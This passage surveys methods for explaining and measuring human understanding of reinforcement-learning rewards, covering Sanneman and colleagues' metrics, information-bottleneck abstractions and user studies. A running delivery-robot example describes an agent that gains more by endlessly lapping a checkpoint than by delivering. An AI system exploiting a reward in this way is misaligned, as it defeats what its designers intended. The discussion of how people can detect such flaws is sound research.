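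For example, if a reader answers 60% of questions correctly without the summary, 75% with it and 90% with the full reward, the gain is 0.5. If the reader gets only 62% right with the full reward, the questions are too hard for them, so the test can't show much about any summary.

Other controls deal with particular faults:

- Give the reader a summary of a different reward. If the answers stay the same, the reader is relying on general knowledge.
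- Include rewards that nobody would guess, such as one that penalises deliveries, or replace telling names like "delivery" with neutral ones.
- Have the reader write down the reward and let a planner work out the behaviour. If this gives better predictions than the reader's own, the reader understood the reward but couldn't plan.
- Limit the length of the summary, because a copy of the reward's code would otherwise get full marks.
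- Use several kinds of reader, because a score from a single trained reader, such as Wehner and colleagues' neural network, may not carry over to others.

Yang and colleagues similarly used language models as readers in 2025, but they scored explanations of single decisions rather than summaries of a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rebuilt whole rewards in 2026, but they did so to compare ways of writing rewards rather than to grade the descriptions. The regret from acting on those rebuilt rewards is unknown.

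## What people understand, and at what effort

People lose track of long explanations and give up on hard ones, so a summary meant for them needs a test of what they understood and how much effort it took. Researchers have asked participants very different questions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, people described an agent's decisions in their own words. Septon and colleagues asked which of two reward terms an agent prioritised, and Amir and Amir asked which of two agents played better. An explanation can help people answer one of these questions but not another, so the results are hard to compare.

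### Four tests of understanding

In 2021 Sanneman and Shah proposed giving everyone the same four tests:

- **Free response:** the person describes how the robot makes decisions and how much each factor matters.
- **Feature selection:** the person picks the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and gives each a weight.
- **Preferences:** the person picks the best of several trajectories.
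- **Best demonstration:** the person shows the trajectory they think is best under the reward.

The researchers score the first two by turning each answer into a set of features and comparisons between them, then dividing the number of items the answer shares with the true reward by the number that appear in either. For example, someone might write that the delivery robot's reward puts deliveries first and avoiding breakdowns second. The items in this answer are deliveries, breakdowns, and deliveries ranked above breakdowns, while those in the true reward are deliveries, the checkpoint, and deliveries ranked above the checkpoint. Only one of the five distinct items, deliveries, appears in both, so the score is 0.2.

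The preference score is the share of correct choices. A person who guesses between two trajectories is right half the time on average.

Later experiments used a simpler measure called feature ranking, in which people put a given list of features in order of importance:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_T| / |W_H ∪ W_T|.

Here W_H is the set of pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking and W_T is the set in the true ranking. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has weights of 10 for a delivery, 1 for the checkpoint and −0.1 for the battery. The true order by size is delivery, checkpoint, battery. A person who swaps the first two gets two of the three comparisons right. Together, the two rankings contain four distinct comparisons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

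A feature ranking doesn't show how far apart the weights are. Lowering the checkpoint's weight from 1 to 0.4 would leave the ranking unchanged, but with γ = 0.95 it would reduce the value of endless laps from 18 to 6, and the robot would deliver instead.

The best demonstration score is based on regret, rescaled so that the best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ₋)).

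R is the return under the true reward, ξ* is the best trajectory, ξ_H is the person's and ξ₋ is the worst. The 2021 version divided by R(ξ*) alone, which fails when every return is negative. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1, someone who took 10 steps when 5 were enough would score 2, while a perfect answer would score 1.

The newer formula depends heavily on how bad the worst option is, so a high score may show only that the person avoided a disaster. Without the battery cost, endless laps are worth 20 and an immediate delivery is worth 10, which is the lowest return available. A person who demonstrates a delivery therefore scores 0. If the robot can also give up for a return of 0, the same demonstration scores 0.5. If it can drive into a river for a return of −100, the demonstration scores 0.92.

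Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested whether the four scores measure the same thing. She ran an experiment with human subjects, then a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain why some scores rise and fall together. The analysis found two, feature alignment (how well a person's features and weights match the agent's) and policy alignment (how well the resulting behaviour matches). The journal article *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) covers the validation of these measures.

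A study that tests only one kind of understanding therefore provides little evidence about the other. The policy scores were also more weakly related to their underlying quantity than the feature scores were, probably because policy scores depend on how well people plan as well.

### Showing the reward against showing behaviour

Sanneman and Shah had guessed that explanations showing features suit simple rewards and those showing behaviour suit complex ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they compared a broad range of both kinds, using rewards with different numbers of features.

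People understood less and had a higher workload when there were more features. Showing people the reward directly was effective whether there were few features or many. Among the other explanations, abstractions, which merge features into broader ones, helped understanding most. Complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. In the more complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

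Both successful approaches describe features, so this result counts against the expectation that behaviour would explain complex rewards better. But it does so only when the complexity comes from the number of features. The expectation also covered features that people cannot interpret and environments with many states, where a list of weights should be much less useful.

Sanneman's thesis adds experiments in which people did other tasks at the same time or more agents shared the work. Together, her experiments suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload down. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the domain and the user. People also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, perhaps because several agents with simple, separate plans are easier to follow than a few agents with complicated ones.

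Direct display may have done so well because a list of weights leaves nothing out, whereas a few clips of behaviour usually fit many different rewards. The tests may also have favoured direct display. In two of the four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed, people have to give features and their weights, which they can simply repeat if they have just seen the list. Reward bars had a similar advantage in the study by Septon and colleagues.

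I doubt that direct display would work as well for a reward with hundreds of features. Three features make only three pairs to compare, while a hundred make 4,950. In the experiment, understanding fell as features were added, and it would presumably fall further with a larger set. A reward computed by a neural network from pixels or text may have no readable features to list. Someone would first have to replace the network's inputs with concepts that people recognise, and the display would then show an abstraction of the reward.

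### Choosing an abstraction automatically

In these comparisons, people had designed the abstractions by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah generate them with an algorithm in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024, first appeared in 2023). The algorithm groups the inputs of a reward function, so a reader has to learn one value per group instead of one per input.

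The method is called the information bottleneck. Let X be an input, such as a square on a map, Y its reward and Z the group that contains it. The algorithm chooses the groups to

maximise I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards groups that reveal a lot about the reward. The second, called complexity, penalises groups that reveal a lot about the exact input. When β is high, complexity is expensive, so the algorithm merges more inputs, starting with those whose rewards are similar.

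Complexity is zero if every input is in the same group. When each input belongs to exactly one group, complexity is the entropy of the group sizes:

I(X; Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z), summed over all groups z.

Two equally large groups have a complexity of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3 bits.

Sanneman and colleagues measure the error of a grouping by its distortion, the mean squared error from replacing each input's reward with the average reward of its group.

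Earlier research on language partly motivated the method. It found that the words for colours and family relations in many languages are close to the best possible trade-off between informing a listener and keeping the vocabulary simple. For example, "crimson" conveys more than "red", but it gives speakers one more word to learn.

The delivery robot shows what this trade-off can miss. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for delivering, 1 for doing a lap and 0 for giving up, and all three actions count equally. The table uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and gives every action the average reward of its group.

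| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Endless laps | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0 | 20.2 | 73 | 3.7 |
| Delivery / lap and give up | 0.92 | 0.17 | 10 | 10 |
| Give up / delivery and lap | 0.92 | 13.5 | 110 | 5.5 |
| Lap / delivery and give up | 0.92 | 16.7 | 20 | 5 |
| All separate | 1.58 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

With two groups, "10 for a delivery, 0.5 for anything else" has by far the lowest distortion. But it is the only row that doesn't predict endless laps, because laps and delivery come out exactly equal. Distortion is a mean squared error, so an error of half a point adds little to it, even if the agent can collect that half point repeatedly.

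### What the experiments found

Sanneman and colleagues tested the predictions that people understand the reward less well as distortion rises and that their workload rises with complexity. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a set of six questions that people answer after a task. Some earlier studies found that explanations reduced workload by giving people information they needed, others found that the extra information increased it, and still others found little effect.

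The first experiment used 5 × 5 grids in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth 1 and the others were worth less the further they were from it, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In the "random" grid, each square had a random reward. Participants saw a heat map of the groups, which showed one to eight regions. They then ranked features and drew what they thought was the highest-earning path from a start square to a goal square.

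Lower distortion normally requires higher complexity, so the researchers needed a way to vary the two separately. They made extra maps that grouped squares by horizontal or vertical position instead of by reward. A map of vertical strips can have as many regions as a good map and still show little about the reward. Three kinds of map at five levels of complexity gave 15 maps for each grid.

The second experiment replaced the squares with colours. In one version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the blue values into eight bands and gave each band a reward, so similar colours could have very different rewards. For the demonstration, participants planned a path through a separate grid to collect coloured samples.

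Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed the colour experiment. The researchers excluded six people from the grid experiment and two from the colour experiment for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
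|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in bands | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The first prediction held for feature ranking in every case. However, some of the correlation between distortion and ranking score probably follows from how the maps were made. If a map puts ten squares in one region, even a perfect reader can't use it to rank one above another. In the grid experiment, the fitted line for feature ranking falls from 0.35 at zero distortion to 0.12 at a distortion of 0.25. Someone who ranked the squares at random without ties would average about a third, so scores as low as 0.12 suggest that participants left squares tied when the map did. The correlation of −0.97 may therefore mainly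 reflect participants' ability to read a heat map.

The demonstrations are better evidence because participants had to use the map to plan a path. For the two grids combined, the fitted score was close to 1 at zero distortion and about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. For the colours, the corresponding trend wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result with colours. Some participants found the best path by luck even when their map contained no useful information, so a good map could improve the results less. The heat map was also separate from the grid in which people planned, so they had to look up each colour and transfer its value to the grid. If the second reason is right, a reward explanation needs to appear where people make the decision.

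Workload rose significantly with complexity only in the random grid. The Manhattan result (p = 0.13) doesn't rule out an effect there, since 45 people are too few to detect a weak correlation reliably. Another possible explanation is that regions of neighbouring squares are easy to take in however many there are. Complexity in bits wouldn't reflect this, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups and counts a compact patch the same as an equal number of scattered squares.

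Complexity had a significant effect on workload when the researchers combined both rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between participants. Each extra bit added about 34 points to the workload score in the grid experiment and 39 in the colour experiment. At zero complexity, the fitted scores were 80 for the grid and 156 for the colours. That gap is about as large as the effect of two bits, which is the difference in complexity between one region and four equal ones. The comparison is rough because different people did the two tasks, but it suggests that simplifying the task or display could reduce effort as much as simplifying the reward.

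Sanneman and colleagues also suspect that smoothly varying rewards are easier to abstract, because feature ranking correlated more strongly with distortion for those rewards. The demonstrations don't support this, since their correlation with distortion was slightly stronger in the random grid.

To use the method, a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity and choose the grouping with the lowest distortion at that complexity. This assumes that workload keeps falling as the explanation gets simpler, but Sanneman and colleagues warn that a very coarse explanation may become harder to interpret. They also ask who sets the limit, since designers might choose more demanding explanations than users would want.

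### How far the results reach

The researchers chose tasks that people could solve once they knew the reward, and checked this in pilot studies. This was sensible because otherwise a bad demonstration could have come from poor planning instead of poor understanding. However, it also removed the main difficulty in understanding most rewards, since the total reward for a path across 25 squares is the sum of only a few numbers.

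All of this research studied small reward functions. The 2021 proposal covers only linear rewards, and the grid and colour rewards had inputs that people could see at a glance. The algorithm needs the true reward function, and its exact version may not scale to larger problems, though approximate versions exist.

Participants in the grid and colour experiments were recruited online. They spent about 20 minutes on the grid survey and 28 on the colour survey, and were paid $7 or $10, with a $20 bonus for the best performers. The experiments are a reasonable test of first impressions, but an engineer might study a reward for days and has more reason to look for faults. Sanneman and her co-authors also developed the categories of explanation, the tests of understanding and the method for generating abstractions, so independent replications with other tests would make the results more convincing.

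### Newer studies

Some recent studies measure understanding by what people can do with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't infer whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

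They model this by giving each feature its own level of attention β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ), summed over all features i,

where θᵢ is the feature's weight and φᵢ its total over the trajectory. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations are equally likely for every value of θᵢ, so they can't reveal the weight. The robot deals with this in three stages:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, and compares this with simulations in which the agent either pursued or ignored that feature. A language model supplies a prior that favours features relevant to the task.
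2. It names the feature that the person seems to have neglected, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.
3. It fits the reward to all the demonstrations, giving more weight to those in which the person was attending to the feature in question.

Suppose every demonstration given to the delivery robot ends with one delivery, but the number of laps ranges from zero to five. The robot would ask about the checkpoint.

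In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after reading a sentence in which the robot named a feature than after watching its behaviour or receiving no guidance. This fits the earlier finding that direct information about features is effective, and reading one sentence takes little effort. But the sentence also told people what to pay attention to, so they could have given better demonstrations by following that instruction, without understanding anything else about the robot's reward.

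*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests explanations in a similar coffee task, where people choose between trajectories instead of demonstrating them. Participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The researchers measured the quality of the reward the robot learned, and asked participants how easy the questions were, whether they understood why they were being asked, and whether they could express what the robot needed to learn. Participants knew the four objectives beforehand, which included keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, so the study tests whether explanations help people teach a reward they already know, not whether they help people discover one.

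*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a stricter test of behaviour. Participants learn the policies of a taxi that delivers packages and a robot that can pick up a skateboard, then predict what each does in environments they haven't seen. They need to know how each one trades off its rewards, because remembering the routes they saw isn't enough to predict correctly. The researchers examine whether seeing erroneous examples and explaining things to themselves helps participants.

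None of the participants in these experiments had to find a fault in a reward, which engineers need to do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) come closer to this problem in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They propose a measure to help practitioners tell whether a reward function matches what a stakeholder wants.

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could tell all participants that the delivery robot is supposed to deliver parcels and that γ = 0.95. Half would see a reward of 10 for a delivery and 1 for a lap, and the other half would see 10 and 0.4. Researchers would then ask whether the robot will do its job. Without the second group, people who distrust every reward would get full marks. Both groups would have complete information about the reward and would score the same for ranking delivery above laps. But to answer correctly, they would have to realise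 that endless laps are worth 20 times the reward for one lap, which is 20 for the first group and 8 for the second.
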